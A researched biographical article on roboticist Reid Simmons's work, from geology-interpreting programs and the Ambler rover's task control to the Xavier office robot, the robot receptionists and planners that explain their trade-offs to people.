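# Reid Simmons: career and research in robot autonomy and human-robot interaction

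## From MIT to planetary rovers: programs that plan, check and repair (1982 to the early 2000s)

Reid Simmons is a research professor of robotics and computer science at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, where he has worked since 1988. His university profile, *Reid Simmons*, lists a bachelor's degree in computer science from the State University of New York at Buffalo and a master's degree and a doctorate in artificial intelligence from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). His research began with programs that repair their own faulty reasoning, then moved to planetary rovers and office robots, and later to robots that interact with people and explain their decisions.

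Most of this work concerns autonomy, a robot's ability to carry out a task over time without step-by-step human control. Much of the later work belongs to human-robot interaction, the study of how people and robots communicate, cooperate and share space. Both fields use two terms from the mathematics of decision-making. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each situation a robot may meet, and a reward function is a numerical statement of what the robot is trying to achieve and avoid. Simmons's first programs, which dealt with rocks, used neither and did not control a robot.

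### Reconstructing the history of a rock formation

Geologic interpretation is an exercise for first-year geology students. They study a drawing of a vertical slice through the ground, with a legend naming the rocks, and work out which events produced it and in what order. *Spatial and Temporal Reasoning in Geologic Map Interpretation* (Simmons, 1982) described how a program might do the same. It introduced a technique Simmons called imagining, in which the program checks a proposed history by simulating it. Imagining became the subject of his master's thesis, which Randall Davis supervised and Simmons submitted to MIT in May 1983.

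The problem requires two kinds of knowledge that do not combine easily. Associational rules link a visible pattern directly to a conclusion, as when a geologist sees one rock cutting across another and concludes that the first is younger. Such rules are fast, but each covers one small spot and is reliable only if events elsewhere have not interfered. A causal model describes what each event does to the rocks, so it can represent how one event alters the results of another, but running it takes far more computation.

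*Representing and Reasoning About Change in Geologic Interpretation* (Simmons, 1983), the revised version of Simmons's master's thesis, works through a cross-section that contains sandstone, shale, mafic igneous rock (dark rock that solidified from magma) and a fault. The first phase uses rules to generate a candidate history. The igneous rock crosses both the shale and the sandstone, so it must have forced its way in after they were there. The fault also crosses both layers, so it is younger than they are. Sedimentary rock settles from above onto the Earth's surface, so the shale came after the sandstone. A few such inferences yield a partial order of events without any simulation.

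In the second phase, the program tests the candidate with two simulations. The first is qualitative and records when each body of rock appears, how its properties change and when it disappears. The program uses this record to determine which measurements of the present drawing can stand in for past quantities. For instance, if a single tilt is the only event that changed the sandstone's slope, the slope in the drawing is the angle of that tilt. The second simulation is quantitative and uses these values to redraw the cross-section event by event. The program then compares the final drawing with the original. Simmons built five separate representations for this work. One of them, the quantity lattice, represented partly known numbers as orderings and ranges, because geologists often know that one thing is thicker or older than another without knowing by how much.

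The solution to the example has seven events: deposit the sandstone, deposit the shale, uplift, intrude the igneous rock, tilt, fault, erode. The partial order that the rules produced lacks the uplift and the tilt, because no boundary between two rocks shows that they happened. A third phase has to add such events. Simmons used a simplified "layer cake" geology in which every deposit is horizontal, so a simulated history without the tilt ends in level beds. If the beds in the drawing slope, the mismatch is a clue to the missing event.

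In 1983 Simmons had built only the simulator. Four years later, in *Generate, Test and Debug*, Simmons and Davis (1987) reported that the whole method worked in three domains. *Combining Associational and Causal Reasoning to Solve Interpretation and Planning Problems* (Simmons, 1988), the report of his doctoral thesis, identifies them as geologic interpretation, the blocks world (a standard puzzle about stacking blocks) and the Tower of Hanoi (a puzzle about moving a pile of discs between pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one). The two puzzles are planning problems, and the method carries over to them because in both planning and interpretation the program looks for a sequence of events that leads to a given end state, whether that is a planner's goal or the geology shown in the drawing.

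The finished method, Generate, Test and Debug (GTD), differs from the 1983 proposal chiefly in how it handles failure. When a test fails, the tester passes on the chain of events and assumptions that caused the wrong result. The debugger follows this chain back to an assumption that the generator made and replaces it. In the geology example, the faulty assumption would be that nothing changed the slope of the beds after they were deposited, and the repair would be to insert an event that changes slopes. The debugging strategies contain no geological knowledge. In *A Theory of Debugging Plans and Interpretations* (1988), Simmons argued that a small set of assumptions, each with its own repair strategies, accounts for a wide range of bugs across many domains.

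Simmons acknowledged that causal debugging takes a lot of computation, so the program uses it only when the quick rules have produced a wrong hypothesis. This works well if the rules are usually right or nearly right, and if the causal model is good enough to reveal their errors. Layer-cake geology, blocks and discs all meet the second condition fairly easily, because a programmer can write down everything that each event does. At Carnegie Mellon, Simmons extended this work a little with MIDAS, a program that answers "what if" questions about physical events and explains their effects. Simmons (1991), in *Integrating multiple representations for incremental, causal simulation*, tested it on geology and on semiconductor fabrication, where engineers also lay down layers and cut them away. By then, though, he was putting most of his effort into a machine whose surroundings nobody could describe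 in advance.

### The Ambler

NASA was paying Carnegie Mellon to develop a robot that could explore Mars. In *A Task Control Architecture for Autonomous Robots*, Simmons and Mitchell expected such a rover to receive commands from Earth only about once every eight hours, with a communication delay of about half an hour. The rover needed autonomy because nobody on Earth could steer it around a boulder under those conditions.

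The robot was the Ambler, a six-legged walker designed by John Bares. According to the *1990 Year End Report* (Whittaker, Kanade and Mitchell, 1991), it weighed 2,500 kilograms and could raise its body to a full height of six metres. William Whittaker, Takeo Kanade and Tom Mitchell led the project, and Simmons and Eric Krotkov were among the faculty who worked on it. The legs were mounted in two stacks of three, each around a central shaft. Each leg could swing and reach horizontally and had a separate vertical link. In the robot's "circulating" gait, the rearmost leg passed all the others to become the front one, so a journey took fewer steps. Separate motors handled lifting and propulsion, so the robot could level itself without propelling itself. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Ambler*, it could still walk after losing up to two legs.

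Legs suit a landscape of rocks and ditches because they need only scattered patches of firm ground, whereas wheels need a continuous path. But a person or a program has to choose each foothold. The group began with one leg, hung from a carriage that rolled along an overhead rail. Krotkov, Simmons and Thorpe (1990), in *Single Leg Walking with Integrated Perception, Planning, and Control*, reported that this rig crossed hundreds of metres of rugged terrain, with obstacles too tall to step over and trenches too deep to step into. It ran five specialised processes for perception, planning and real-time control, and a sixth, Simmons's speciality, that coordinated them.

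### How the Task Control Architecture takes a step

Simmons's Task Control Architecture (TCA) was a general framework for task-level control, the software that breaks a robot's goal into steps, orders them, monitors them and handles failures. Simmons and Mitchell likened TCA to an operating system because it supplied services that any robot program would need and left the robot's particular skills to separate modules. The modules communicated only through a central process, which decided when to deal with each message and which module should handle it.

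When the Ambler has to walk along a curve, a module sends the central process a goal message, and TCA places this goal at the top of a task tree. The module responsible for meeting the goal sends queries for information such as the robot's position or an elevation map made from laser scans. It then issues smaller goals and commands, which TCA attaches as branches. A gait planner chooses which leg to move and how the body moves afterwards, keeping the centre of gravity where the robot would stay upright even if any single leg failed. A footfall planner rates the ground for slope, roughness and curvature, and combines these features using a neural network trained on people's preferences about where a foot should go. Simmons worked on this network with the graduate student Goang Tay Hsu. Another planner computes a path for the leg over or around obstacles.

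The lowest branches of the tree are commands to the motors. The controller lifts the leg and allows no horizontal movement until force sensors on the foot detect that it has left the ground. As the foot comes down, the controller stops all motion once the force on the foot passes a set threshold. The body then moves forward over its new support.

TCA used ordering constraints to control when all of this happened. It gave every goal two time intervals, one for planning it and one for achieving it, and programmers could constrain them separately. For example, the body could not move until the leg had landed, but the robot could plan the next step in the meantime. A module that sent a goal message could also carry on without waiting for the result. The first walking program did not use these features and sensed, planned and acted in strict sequence. Simmons changed it so that the robot planned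 one step while executing another, as he reported in *Concurrent planning and execution for autonomous robots* (1992). The change raised walking speed by more than 30% and took fairly little reprogramming.

Monitors attached to the tree handle execution monitoring, checking during a task whether actions have their expected effects. A point monitor tests a condition once, such as whether a move ended at the intended place. An interval monitor tests repeatedly over a period, for example for a low battery. When a monitor detects an error, it sends a failure message, and an exception handler uses the tree to choose a response. If a foot has come down in the wrong place, the handler might have the step replanned with an added constraint, go further up the tree and replan the whole stretch, or insert a corrective movement.

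Simmons and Mitchell cited GTD's 1988 theory of debugging when they predicted that the dependencies recorded in the tree would help a robot diagnose its errors. TCA was more modest than the theory. It relied on handlers that a programmer had written for specific failures, whereas GTD traced a fault to its cause by general reasoning. This was probably a sensible trade for a walking robot, since a handler can respond quickly and does not need a complete causal model of the terrain.

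Simmons and Mitchell tested other parts of the design on the Hero, a small commercial wheeled robot with an arm, which was meant to collect cups from the laboratory floor and fetch printouts. In the scenario they described, the robot stops collecting cups to handle a more urgent printing job, finds the door closed and its battery low, puts the paper down near the printer and goes to recharge. They also wanted the robot to explain its decisions and actions to people, an aim Simmons returned to about thirty years later.

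### Central control and its critics

TCA sent every message through one central process, which could become a bottleneck and could not react as fast as a direct link between sensor and motor. Simmons and Mitchell accepted that TCA did not suit robots that needed very quick reflexes, such as race-car drivers. A message took about 50 milliseconds to make a round trip, which was fast enough for their robots. For emergencies, they put reflexes outside the central system. When the Hero's sensors indicated a collision, the robot stopped at once and then notified TCA, which could plan a recovery.

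Rodney Brooks, who had supplied some of the code for Simmons's master's project, developed the rival approach. He built robots from layers of simple behaviours in which a higher layer could interfere with the workings of a lower one. Simmons and Mitchell objected to this interference because they wanted modules that engineers could treat as black boxes and connect without unexpected effects.

In *Structured Control for Autonomous Robots*, Simmons (1994) described a method for building robot control systems that combines planning with reaction. Engineers first write deliberative components, which plan ahead and handle normal situations. They then add reactive behaviours for exceptional situations and specify when each behaviour may become active. These limits matter more as the number of behaviours grows, because two reactions that are harmless separately may conflict when active at the same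 time. Simmons had already used this method on the Ambler, as described in *Monitoring And Error Recovery For Autonomous Walking* (1992), adding monitors and recovery strategies without changing the basic walking program. By 1994, half a dozen mobile robot systems used TCA.

Using this approach, the Ambler walked well over a kilometre in total without human control in 1990, in a large hall with a floor of sand, boulders, trenches and a ramp. It averaged 35 centimetres a minute, a pace at which a kilometre takes nearly 48 hours. The robot was moving 75% of the time, while planning and perception were each active for about half of it, so the planners were not the main cause of the slow pace. For NASA, it took about 25 autonomous steps over rolling sand and boulders and out of a trench a metre deep. Whittaker and colleagues also reported the trials' limits: a crane sling normally held the robot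 in case it fell, its computers and power supply were not yet on board, and its motors and electronics drew about 1,800 watts before it took a step.

Outdoor trials followed. In *Perception, Planning, and Control for Autonomous Walking with the Ambler Planetary Rover*, Krotkov and Simmons (1996), who had helped build the robot, concluded that the indoor and outdoor tests had borne out their highly deliberative approach, in which the robot plans each step in detail and checks it for safety before moving. *Design of a walking robot*, which describes the later walking robot Daedalus, counts TCA, the gait and the map-building among the Ambler project's major advances, but the Daedalus designers were borrowing from the Ambler and had reason to think well of it.

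### Nomad, a new language and the model checker

After the walking machine, Simmons and his colleagues continued to use the software on wheeled vehicles, first in trials of a prototype lunar rover in the mid-1990s and then on Nomad, the rover that searched for meteorites in Antarctica. A Carnegie Mellon University account of his research names Nomad as a testbed for task-level control and failure detection. Bullwinkle, a testbed for Mars exploration, and the office robot Xavier served the same purposes. On these machines, he wanted to go beyond handling foreseen errors. His plans included diagnosis from models of how the robot should behave, layered monitors to catch situations that no programmer had anticipated, and new monitors that the robot would learn from experience. The diagnosis would use causal models, as his thesis had, but of the robot's own machinery instead of rocks.

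TCA's successor was the Task Description Language (TDL), which Simmons and Apfelbaum presented in *A Task Description Language for Robot Control* (1998). TDL extends the programming language C++ with syntax for dividing tasks, synchronising them, monitoring them and handling exceptions. For example, a programmer can write a task for taking a step, give it subtasks for the leg and the body, make the body wait for the leg, and specify a response to failure. A compiler translates TDL code into ordinary C++, which builds and manages the task tree through a library that runs on different kinds of computer. Simmons's group put communication between programs into a separate package, IPC. More than a dozen mobile robot projects, at Carnegie Mellon and elsewhere, used TCA or TDL.

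Concurrency had made the Ambler faster, but it also made robot software harder to trust. When several tasks run at once, an error may appear only when events happen in one rare order, which a test drive can easily miss. While TCA was still in use, *Task-level control for autonomous robots* mentioned tools under development for viewing a robot system graphically and validating its behaviour. Around 2000 Simmons took up a more rigorous approach with Charles Pecheur of the NASA Ames Research Center in California.

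They used model checking. A model checker takes a finite description of a system and examines every state the system could reach to determine whether a required property always holds, such as that two tasks never end up waiting for each other forever. If the property fails, the checker produces a counter-example, a sequence of events that leads to the violation. But model checkers such as SMV require descriptions in their own formal notation, which robot engineers do not write in. Translating by hand is laborious, and a mistake can invalidate the result.

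Simmons and Pecheur therefore worked on automatic translators for TDL and for Livingstone, a NASA Ames system that diagnoses faults from a model of a spacecraft's or robot's components. The translator converts the engineer's model into SMV, the checker examines it, and a second translation puts any counter-example back into the engineer's original notation. Carnegie Mellon University describes the goal as making the technique easy and powerful enough for regular use in development, so that engineers find errors early and spend less time on testing. The guarantee covers only the model, so if the model omits how a wheel slips on ice, a perfect result from the checker does not rule out errors caused by that slipping.

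Like the causal explanation in GTD, a counter-example shows how a plan goes wrong. Simmons's thesis program repaired its own hypothesis, but an engineer has to correct the errors a model checker finds, so the project included research on explaining counter-examples and displaying them visually. *A Suite of Tools for Debugging Distributed Autonomous Systems*, a 2004 paper by David Kortenkamp, Simmons and two colleagues, also dealt with helping human debuggers; it is listed in *Reid G. Simmons*, his entry in the computer science bibliography DBLP. With Håkan Younes, Simmons went on to work on systems whose behaviour involves chance. For these systems it is often useful to know how probable a failure is within a given time, and their statistical method addresses this by sampling many simulated runs instead of examining every possible state.

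## Robots in corridors and lobbies: from Xavier to the robot receptionists (1993 to 2017)

Simmons led the project on Xavier, an office robot that Carnegie Mellon graduate students built in 1993. According to the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Xavier*, the robot had a four-wheeled base 24 inches across, bumpers, sonar, a laser sensor and a pair of cameras on a movable head. The aim was a robot that could run reliably for long periods, learn about its surroundings and deal with people in a socially acceptable way.

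Most of the early work went into making the robots reliable. Office floors are flat, but corridors look much alike, so a robot that misses a doorway can end up at the wrong office without hitting anything.

### Navigating by probabilities

Robots of the time usually found their way by one of two methods. Metric navigation follows measured instructions, such as "go forward ten metres, then turn right", and fails when the wheels slip or the map is slightly wrong. Landmark navigation follows instructions such as "take the second corridor on the right", and fails when the sensors miss an opening or confuse two similar doors. Both methods usually keep a single estimate of the robot's position. Simmons's doctoral student Sven Koenig pointed out in *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information* (1997) that if this estimate proves wrong, the robot is lost and has to work out its position from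 scratch.

Simmons and Koenig (1995), in *Probabilistic Robot Navigation in Partially Observable Environments*, had the robot keep a probability for every position it might occupy. They used a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model for choosing actions when the robot knows its situation only as a set of probabilities. Xavier was one of the first mobile robots to navigate this way. The program updates the probabilities after every move and sensor reading:

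new(s) = (1/N) · p(o | s) · Σᵣ p(s | r, a) · old(r)

Here old(r) is the probability of position r before the move, p(s | r, a) is the chance that action a takes the robot from r to s, and p(o | s) is the chance of getting sensor reading o at s. The sum runs over all positions r, and N rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

A corridor with two positions illustrates the calculation. Position A has a wall on the left. Position B, one metre further on at the end of the corridor, has an opening on the left. The robot starts with a probability of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, then tries to drive forward. If the move succeeds 90% of the time from A, and a robot already at B stays there, the probabilities become 0.08 for A and 0.92 for B. The left sensor then reports a wall. In Koenig's model of the sensor, an opening produces this report 5% of the time; suppose a real wall produces it 80% of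 the time. Multiplying gives 0.064 for A and 0.046 for B, which rescale to about 0.58 and 0.42. A is now the more likely position, but the next reading may favour B again.

Earlier probabilistic methods often described the robot's position with a bell curve centred on one best guess. Koenig showed that this works badly in offices, because a robot that sees a doorway on its left may be at either of two identical doors, and a single bell curve fitted to both peaks at the blank wall between them. Keeping a separate probability for each position avoids the problem, but it meant dividing the building into coarse steps of one metre. Xavier compensated with low-level routines that kept it centred in the corridor, and it used vision and a neural network to line up with the door at its destination.

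The method also worked with an incomplete map. If nobody had measured a corridor, the model could include a parallel chain of positions for each length the corridor might have, with a probability for each chain. For a corridor between two and ten metres long, this took 188 states, each a combination of place and heading. A more compact version needed only 80, but it recorded how far the robot had come from the last junction and not how far it was from the next. The group switched to the larger version because the lengths on its own maps were not very uncertain, so the extra states added little overhead.

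### What Xavier's builders learned

Some of the lessons came from small mismatches between the model and the building. The first model treated corridor junctions as one metre wide, although the real corridors were two metres wide. Koenig gave the example of a robot that has just entered a junction, when the estimated probability of its being there is only 5%. The left sensor reports an opening, and the probability rises to 51%. Because of delays between programs, the robot rolls forward another metre before it acts. In the model, moving one metre always takes the robot out of the junction, so the probability falls back to 5% even though the robot is still there. Koenig and Simmons fixed this with a slightly larger model of each junction.

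Route planning also needed a compromise, because with thousands of states the group could not compute the best action for every possible set of probabilities. The usual shortcut is to plan as if the robot always knew its position, which favours the shortest route even if the robot will often miss one of its turns. Richard Goodwin's path planner therefore accounted for the time likely to be lost to missed turns and blocked corridors, so it could choose a longer route with turns that were hard to miss. The software then converted the route into a policy that also covered positions off it, so a robot that strayed would head back to the route without a new plan.

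The model's designers initially estimated its probabilities. In *Unsupervised Learning of Probabilistic Models for Robot Navigation*, Koenig and Simmons described how the robot could improve these estimates during ordinary deliveries, without being told its true location. Their method extended the Baum-Welch algorithm, which uses later evidence to correct earlier estimates. For example, if the robot drives three metres and then meets a wall, it was probably three metres from the end of the corridor when it set off. The standard algorithm needed more memory and data than a working robot could supply, so they processed the record of each trip in short overlapping stretches and made similar places share their estimates. In a realistic simulator, the method learned good models from little driving, given only that each corridor was between two and nine metres long. In one experiment, the simulated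 robot passed through every corridor five times.

Xavier's software had four layers that ran at once. From lowest to highest, they were obstacle avoidance, navigation, path planning and task planning. Karen Haigh and Manuela Veloso, a Carnegie Mellon professor who later led the CoBot office robot project, worked on the task planning. Simmons, Goodwin and colleagues reported in *Xavier* (1997) that a version of this system had run almost daily since December 1995. By January 1997 the robot had travelled more than 110 kilometres in answer to over 2,500 requests. Koenig found that the probabilistic method clearly outperformed the landmark navigation Simmons had used before, and the two reported in a 1998 book chapter that the robot completed more than 90% of its trips.

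Most of the requests came through a web page. Xavier was the first autonomous mobile robot that people could command over the web, and visitors could send it to an office to take a picture or tell a knock-knock joke. In *Lessons Learned from Xavier*, Simmons, Lopez Fernandez and colleagues (2000) counted nearly 40,000 requests and 240 kilometres over about four years. Their request total can't be compared directly with the earlier one, because it counts requests received rather than requests the robot acted on. Distance is the better measure of what Xavier did, and 240 kilometres is a great deal for a 1990s robot that shared its corridors with office workers.

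### Queues, lifts and a conference

People expect a robot in a corridor to follow social conventions as well as avoid hitting them. Simmons began to study these conventions, and Carnegie Mellon University lists passing people in hallways, riding in lifts and joining a queue among his examples. With Yasushi Nakauchi, he programmed Xavier to find the end of a line of people and wait its turn. Allison Bruce, Illah Nourbakhsh and Simmons also tested what makes a passer-by stop for a robot. They varied whether the robot had an animated face and whether it turned towards the person it was addressing, and concluded in 2002 that both features made people more willing to interact with it.

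The robot challenge at the 2002 conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), held in Edmonton, Canada, combined several of these skills in one task. A robot had to find the registration desk, register and give a talk about itself. *The AAAI-2002 Robot Challenge* (Kuipers and Stroupe, 2003) describes the obstacles. The desk was two floors down by lift and out of sight of the lift doors, so the robot had to ask for directions, read signs or explore. The area was crowded, and spectators added to the crowd. Teams could map the exhibition hall beforehand, but a robot could use its map only after it had registered.

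Simmons's team entered GRACE, a six-foot talking robot with an animated face on a flat screen, in the Mobile Robot Challenge. Carnegie Mellon built it with the Naval Research Laboratory, Northwestern University, Swarthmore College and the company Metrica. Carnegie Mellon's *GRACE Successfully Completes Mobile Robot Challenge at Artificial Intelligence Conference* reported that on July 31 GRACE found the desk, registered, reached the conference room and gave its presentation.

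GRACE had the most trouble with the queue. Simmons later recalled in a column that a software bug made the robot misjudge where the line ended and barge into the middle of it. His team was mortified, but the audience loved it, and many people told him it was the most "human" moment of the competition. The incident suggests how hard social behaviour is to evaluate, since GRACE pleased the audience by breaking the rule its team had programmed.

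GRACE succeeded an earlier robot, Vikia, at Carnegie Mellon and became a platform for later work on social robots there. According to the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Grace*, the robot competed again in 2003. Marek Michalowski, Selma Šabanović, Simmons and others later had it look for a particular person at a conference by asking people nearby for help.

### Valerie, Tank and Hala

Simmons's group installed a robot near the main entrance of the building that housed the Robotics Institute to study how people treat a robot they pass every day, rather than one that appears at a conference for an hour or so. *Believable Robot Characters* (Simmons, Makatchev and colleagues, 2011) describes this robot, Valerie, and its two successors. Valerie began work in November 2003 as a "roboceptionist", with a cartoon-like face on a 15-inch monitor that could turn and tilt. People typed their questions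 and the robot answered aloud. It could look up offices, give directions and report the weather, and a laser under the ledge of its booth tracked people nearby.

Faculty and students from the university's School of Drama wrote the robot's character, Valerie. She was in her mid-twenties, had trouble with her mother and boyfriend, and wanted to be a lounge singer. Diverse Education's *Robot Debuts as Receptionist at Carnegie Mellon* (2005) described four story lines, on therapy, singing, work and social life, with ten episodes each. Passers-by could overhear Valerie talking on the telephone to friends or to her "motherboard".

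The stories relied on a database that held a timeline for each fact about the character, with separate lines of dialogue for each stretch of time. When a visitor asked who Valerie's boyfriend was, the program found the entry for the current date and spoke the line stored there. It could also answer a question about who her boyfriend was last January. The writers usually produced a year's dialogue at once. Each story built to a climax and a resolution, with some lines anticipating an event and others looking back on it.

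Simmons and colleagues also drew on drama for the robot's timing and expressions. They trained a classifier on several weeks of laser data to predict from a person's position and speed whether that person was likely to stop, and the robot greeted only people who were likely to stop. It blinked, moved its nostrils as if breathing, and glanced down at the keyboard when someone typed. The team meant these details to create the illusion of life that animators aim for, and expected them to make the robot's behaviour easier to predict and more entertaining.

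Valerie's writers had imagined her as naive, a little neurotic and very pleasant, but one stock reply made many visitors think she was snide or even hostile. She failed to understand about a quarter of what people typed, and visitors often got a curt reminder that she could only give directions, sing or report the weather. When Tank replaced her in October 2005, with a new face, a new voice and a backstory that included jobs at NASA and the CIA, the team rewrote all such replies to fit his personality.

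In May 2004, a few months after Valerie's debut, Carnegie Mellon's School of Computer Science gave Simmons its Allen Newell Medal for Research Excellence. The medal honours the AI pioneer who founded the school, which awards it for work that responds to real problems, gets the details right and makes a difference. Steinberg, in *Reid Simmons Wins Allen Newell Medal for Research Excellence*, attributed the award to Simmons's robots that worked on their own for long periods, such as Xavier and Nomad, and to his new social robots, Valerie and GRACE. Randal Bryant, the school's dean, said the work combined Newell's interests in artificial intelligence and in how people use computers, and singled out the everyday problems of standing in line, walking next to someone and being polite.

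A third robot receptionist, Hala, started work in 2008 at the university's campus in Doha, Qatar, at a counter beside human receptionists and security staff. It answered in Arabic or English, whichever the visitor typed. Brett Browning, Majd Sakr and Imran Fanaswala worked on the project, and Maxim Makatchev studied how a robot's face, speech and manner might express a culture. People tend to associate with others who resemble them, which is called homophily, and the team thought visitors might warm to a robot that shared their cultural cues.

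### What a lobby can show

*Designing robots for long-term social interaction* (2005), by Rachel Gockley, Simmons, the Carnegie Mellon design researcher Jodi Forlizzi and others, reported the first long-term results. Over nine months, many visitors continued to use Valerie daily, but few conversations lasted longer than 30 seconds. The robot therefore held some people's interest after the novelty had passed, which a short laboratory study could not have shown. However, visitors who stopped for only half a minute would have heard very little of the story lines, which took months to unfold.

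Gockley, Forlizzi and Simmons then used the robot's face for an experiment. The receptionists had brief emotions tied to particular lines of dialogue, such as frustration at an unintelligible question, and a longer-lasting mood tied to the story. Each story event raised or lowered the mood, most strongly when the event was due to happen, and the effects of overlapping events were added together. A good mood strengthened happy expressions and weakened angry ones. Insults could lower the robot's mood temporarily, and compliments could improve a mood that was already good.

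*Interactions with a moody robot* (2006) compared happy, sad and neutral faces over a long period. On days with many visitors, people interacted with the robot longer when it looked happy or sad than when it looked neutral. On quiet days, they interacted longer when it looked neutral. The faces differed only slightly, so any effect is notable. The effect may have reversed because busy days bring more strangers and quiet days more regulars, but this is hard to establish from a log of typed sentences and durations, which does not record what people thought of the robot's expression.

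Simmons and colleagues acknowledged this limit in 2011. In a lobby, researchers have no independent measure of what users feel or want, and they may need hundreds or thousands of conversations over weeks or months to find a significant result. But they see behaviour that people tend to suppress when they know someone is recording them. The receptionists received foul language, personal questions and proposals of marriage. One faculty member swore at Valerie as a test and complained that the robot did not react properly. The team fixed that, but visitors kept inventing swear words the robot did not know. Researchers in a lobby also reach support staff, parents and children, who seldom volunteer for laboratory studies.

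However, these records include only people who chose to stop, so they provide little information about those who walked past. Comparing one receptionist with another is also risky because Tank differed from Valerie in face, voice, story and decor, and any of these could have changed how people behaved. The mood experiment was stronger on this point because it changed one feature of the same robot.

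### Manners as costs, and motion as expression

Gockley, who later published as Rachel Kirby, returned to the hallway problem in her doctoral research with Simmons and Forlizzi. An ordinary planner looks for the shortest path that avoids obstacles. Her system, COMPANION, also penalizes paths that break social conventions, such as by entering someone's personal space or passing on the left where people keep right. Each convention has a weight, and the planner searches for the path with the lowest weighted total.

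Suppose a robot meets a person in a corridor. Passing on the left takes 10 metres plus a penalty of 3 for using the wrong side, which totals 13. Passing on the right takes 11 metres with no penalty, so the robot keeps right. If a trolley blocks the right-hand side and the only way around it is 20 metres long, the left has the lower total and the robot uses it. A strict rule to keep right would have sent the robot on the long detour. The same planner can handle several situations, including walking beside a person, without a separate program for each. The weights are hard to choose, because someone has to decide how many extra metres politeness is worth, and the answer may differ between a hospital and a railway station, or between countries.

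Heather Knight, another of Simmons's doctoral students, asked whether a robot without a face or arms could communicate through the way it moves. In *Expressive motion with x, y and theta* (2014), she and Simmons drew on the Laban Effort system, which actors and dancers use to describe the manner of a movement, such as whether it is sudden or sustained. They turned it into measurable features of a robot's position and heading. Experts in robotics and theatre supplied sample paths, each meant to convey a particular manner. A program then classified the paths from the features, and people recruited online labelled the same paths by eye. The program matched the intended manner only 41.7% of the time and the people only 41.2%, so the features captured about as much as human observers could see.

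## Robots that explain themselves and learn from people (2018 to 2026)

Kirby's hallway planner weighed politeness against distance, but a person who saw the robot take a longer route could not tell what trade-off it had made. By 2018 Simmons was working with Roykrong Sukkerd and David Garlan of Carnegie Mellon's Institute for Software Research on planners that explain such trade-offs. The program in Simmons's MIT thesis had traced the causes of a wrong result to repair its own hypothesis. The new explanations were for people, who might find a plan logical and still prefer a different one.

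### Explaining a choice by its alternatives

*Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) uses the example of a robot that has to cross a building quickly without hitting obstacles or intruding on private areas. Like Kirby's planner, the robot's planner minimises a weighted total, in this case of expected travel time, collisions and intrusiveness. The person who sent the robot sees the route but does not know the weights.

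Their program gives a contrastive explanation of why the planner chose one option instead of a particular alternative. For each aim, it searches for the best plan that would improve on that aim by a worthwhile amount. It then fills in a fixed sentence pattern saying that another route would have done better on that aim by a certain amount but worse on the others by certain amounts, and that the robot judged the gain not worth the loss. For example, another route might save five minutes but raise the expected number of collisions by 0.4. If no plan can improve on an aim, the robot reports that the plan's value for that aim is already the best possible. Intrusiveness has no natural unit, so the robot describes it by counting places, such as five where it will not intrude and two where it will intrude somewhat.

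The researchers tested the explanations on 99 people recruited online. Each participant received a list of prices, such as a dollar per second of travel, and judged whether the robot's route was the best available at those prices. The route was the best in half of the scenarios, and in the rest the robot had planned with different weights. All participants saw the route and its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness, and 50 of them also saw explanations with one to three alternatives. The explanations multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by 3.8 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 7.1).

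For a typical participant and question, the fitted model implies that explanations raised accuracy from about 68% to 89% when the robot's weights matched the prices, and from about 44% to 75% when they did not. Without explanations, people judging a mismatched plan were slightly less accurate than chance, but about as confident as they were with a matched one. Explanations are most needed for mismatched plans, since a person who cannot recognise a mismatch has no reason to correct the robot.

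However, the experimenters had set the trade-offs, and few real users know how many extra seconds they would accept to avoid a collision. The explanations also listed alternative routes and their figures, so some of the gain may have come from easier arithmetic rather than a better understanding of the robot's reasoning.

### Teaching people what a robot values

A contrastive explanation covers one plan, but people who work beside a robot need to predict what it will do in new places. Michael Lee, Henny Admoni and Simmons, all at the Robotics Institute, tried to teach people to make these predictions by showing them well-chosen examples of the robot's behaviour.

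Their approach is based on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. People seem to do something similar. A manager who sees a new worker arrive on time every day concludes that the worker values punctuality, and expects them to be on time for other events too. In machine teaching, a program uses a model of how the learner, in this case a person, learns to choose the examples that will teach them the most.

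Suppose the robot's reward is a weighted sum of features, such as steps taken and patches of mud crossed. If the robot always maximises its reward and chooses one path over another, the weights must satisfy this inequality:

w · (μ_robot − μ_alternative) ≥ 0

Here w lists the weights, and each μ counts how often each feature occurs along a path. Suppose a delivery robot loses 1 point for each step and an unknown number of points, m, for each patch of mud. If it chooses a path with two more steps and one less patch of mud than the direct path, the inequality becomes −2 + m ≥ 0, so m is at least 2. Elsewhere, avoiding the mud would take four more steps, and the robot walks straight through one patch. This gives 4 − m ≥ 0, so m is at most 4. The two demonstrations together show that m is between 2 and 4. In the researchers' example, the true penalty is 3. An ideal learner gains more from a demonstration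 that leaves fewer weights possible.

People were far from ideal learners in the two online studies that Lee, Admoni and Simmons reported in *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The 162 participants watched an agent move around small grids and then predicted its best path on new ones. The grids showed mud and other objects as abstract shapes, so participants could not rely on what they already thought of mud. In the first study, those who saw the most informative demonstrations predicted 61% of the paths correctly, against 67% for those who saw the least informative, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants also tended to rate the demonstrations with the most information as the least informative.

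The second study tested scaffolding, the teaching practice of building up from easier material. Participants who saw five demonstrations in order of increasing difficulty scored almost the same as those who saw them in reverse. Visual simplicity did help on the hardest tests, where participants scored 45% after demonstrations with little clutter and few changes from one to the next, and 31% after deliberately cluttered and dissimilar ones.

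### Why imagined alternatives matter

One likely weakness was the program's choice of alternative paths. The standard method compares the robot's path with paths that depart from it by a single action and then follow the robot's best policy again, but people do not compare paths this way. Someone who has just seen the robot walk around mud will probably expect it to take the whole four-step detour in the next grid. When it walks straight through instead, the surprised viewer learns that mud carries a smaller penalty than they had thought. The standard method leaves out the full detour, so it can undervalue this demonstration. It can also overvalue others by including comparisons that viewers never make.

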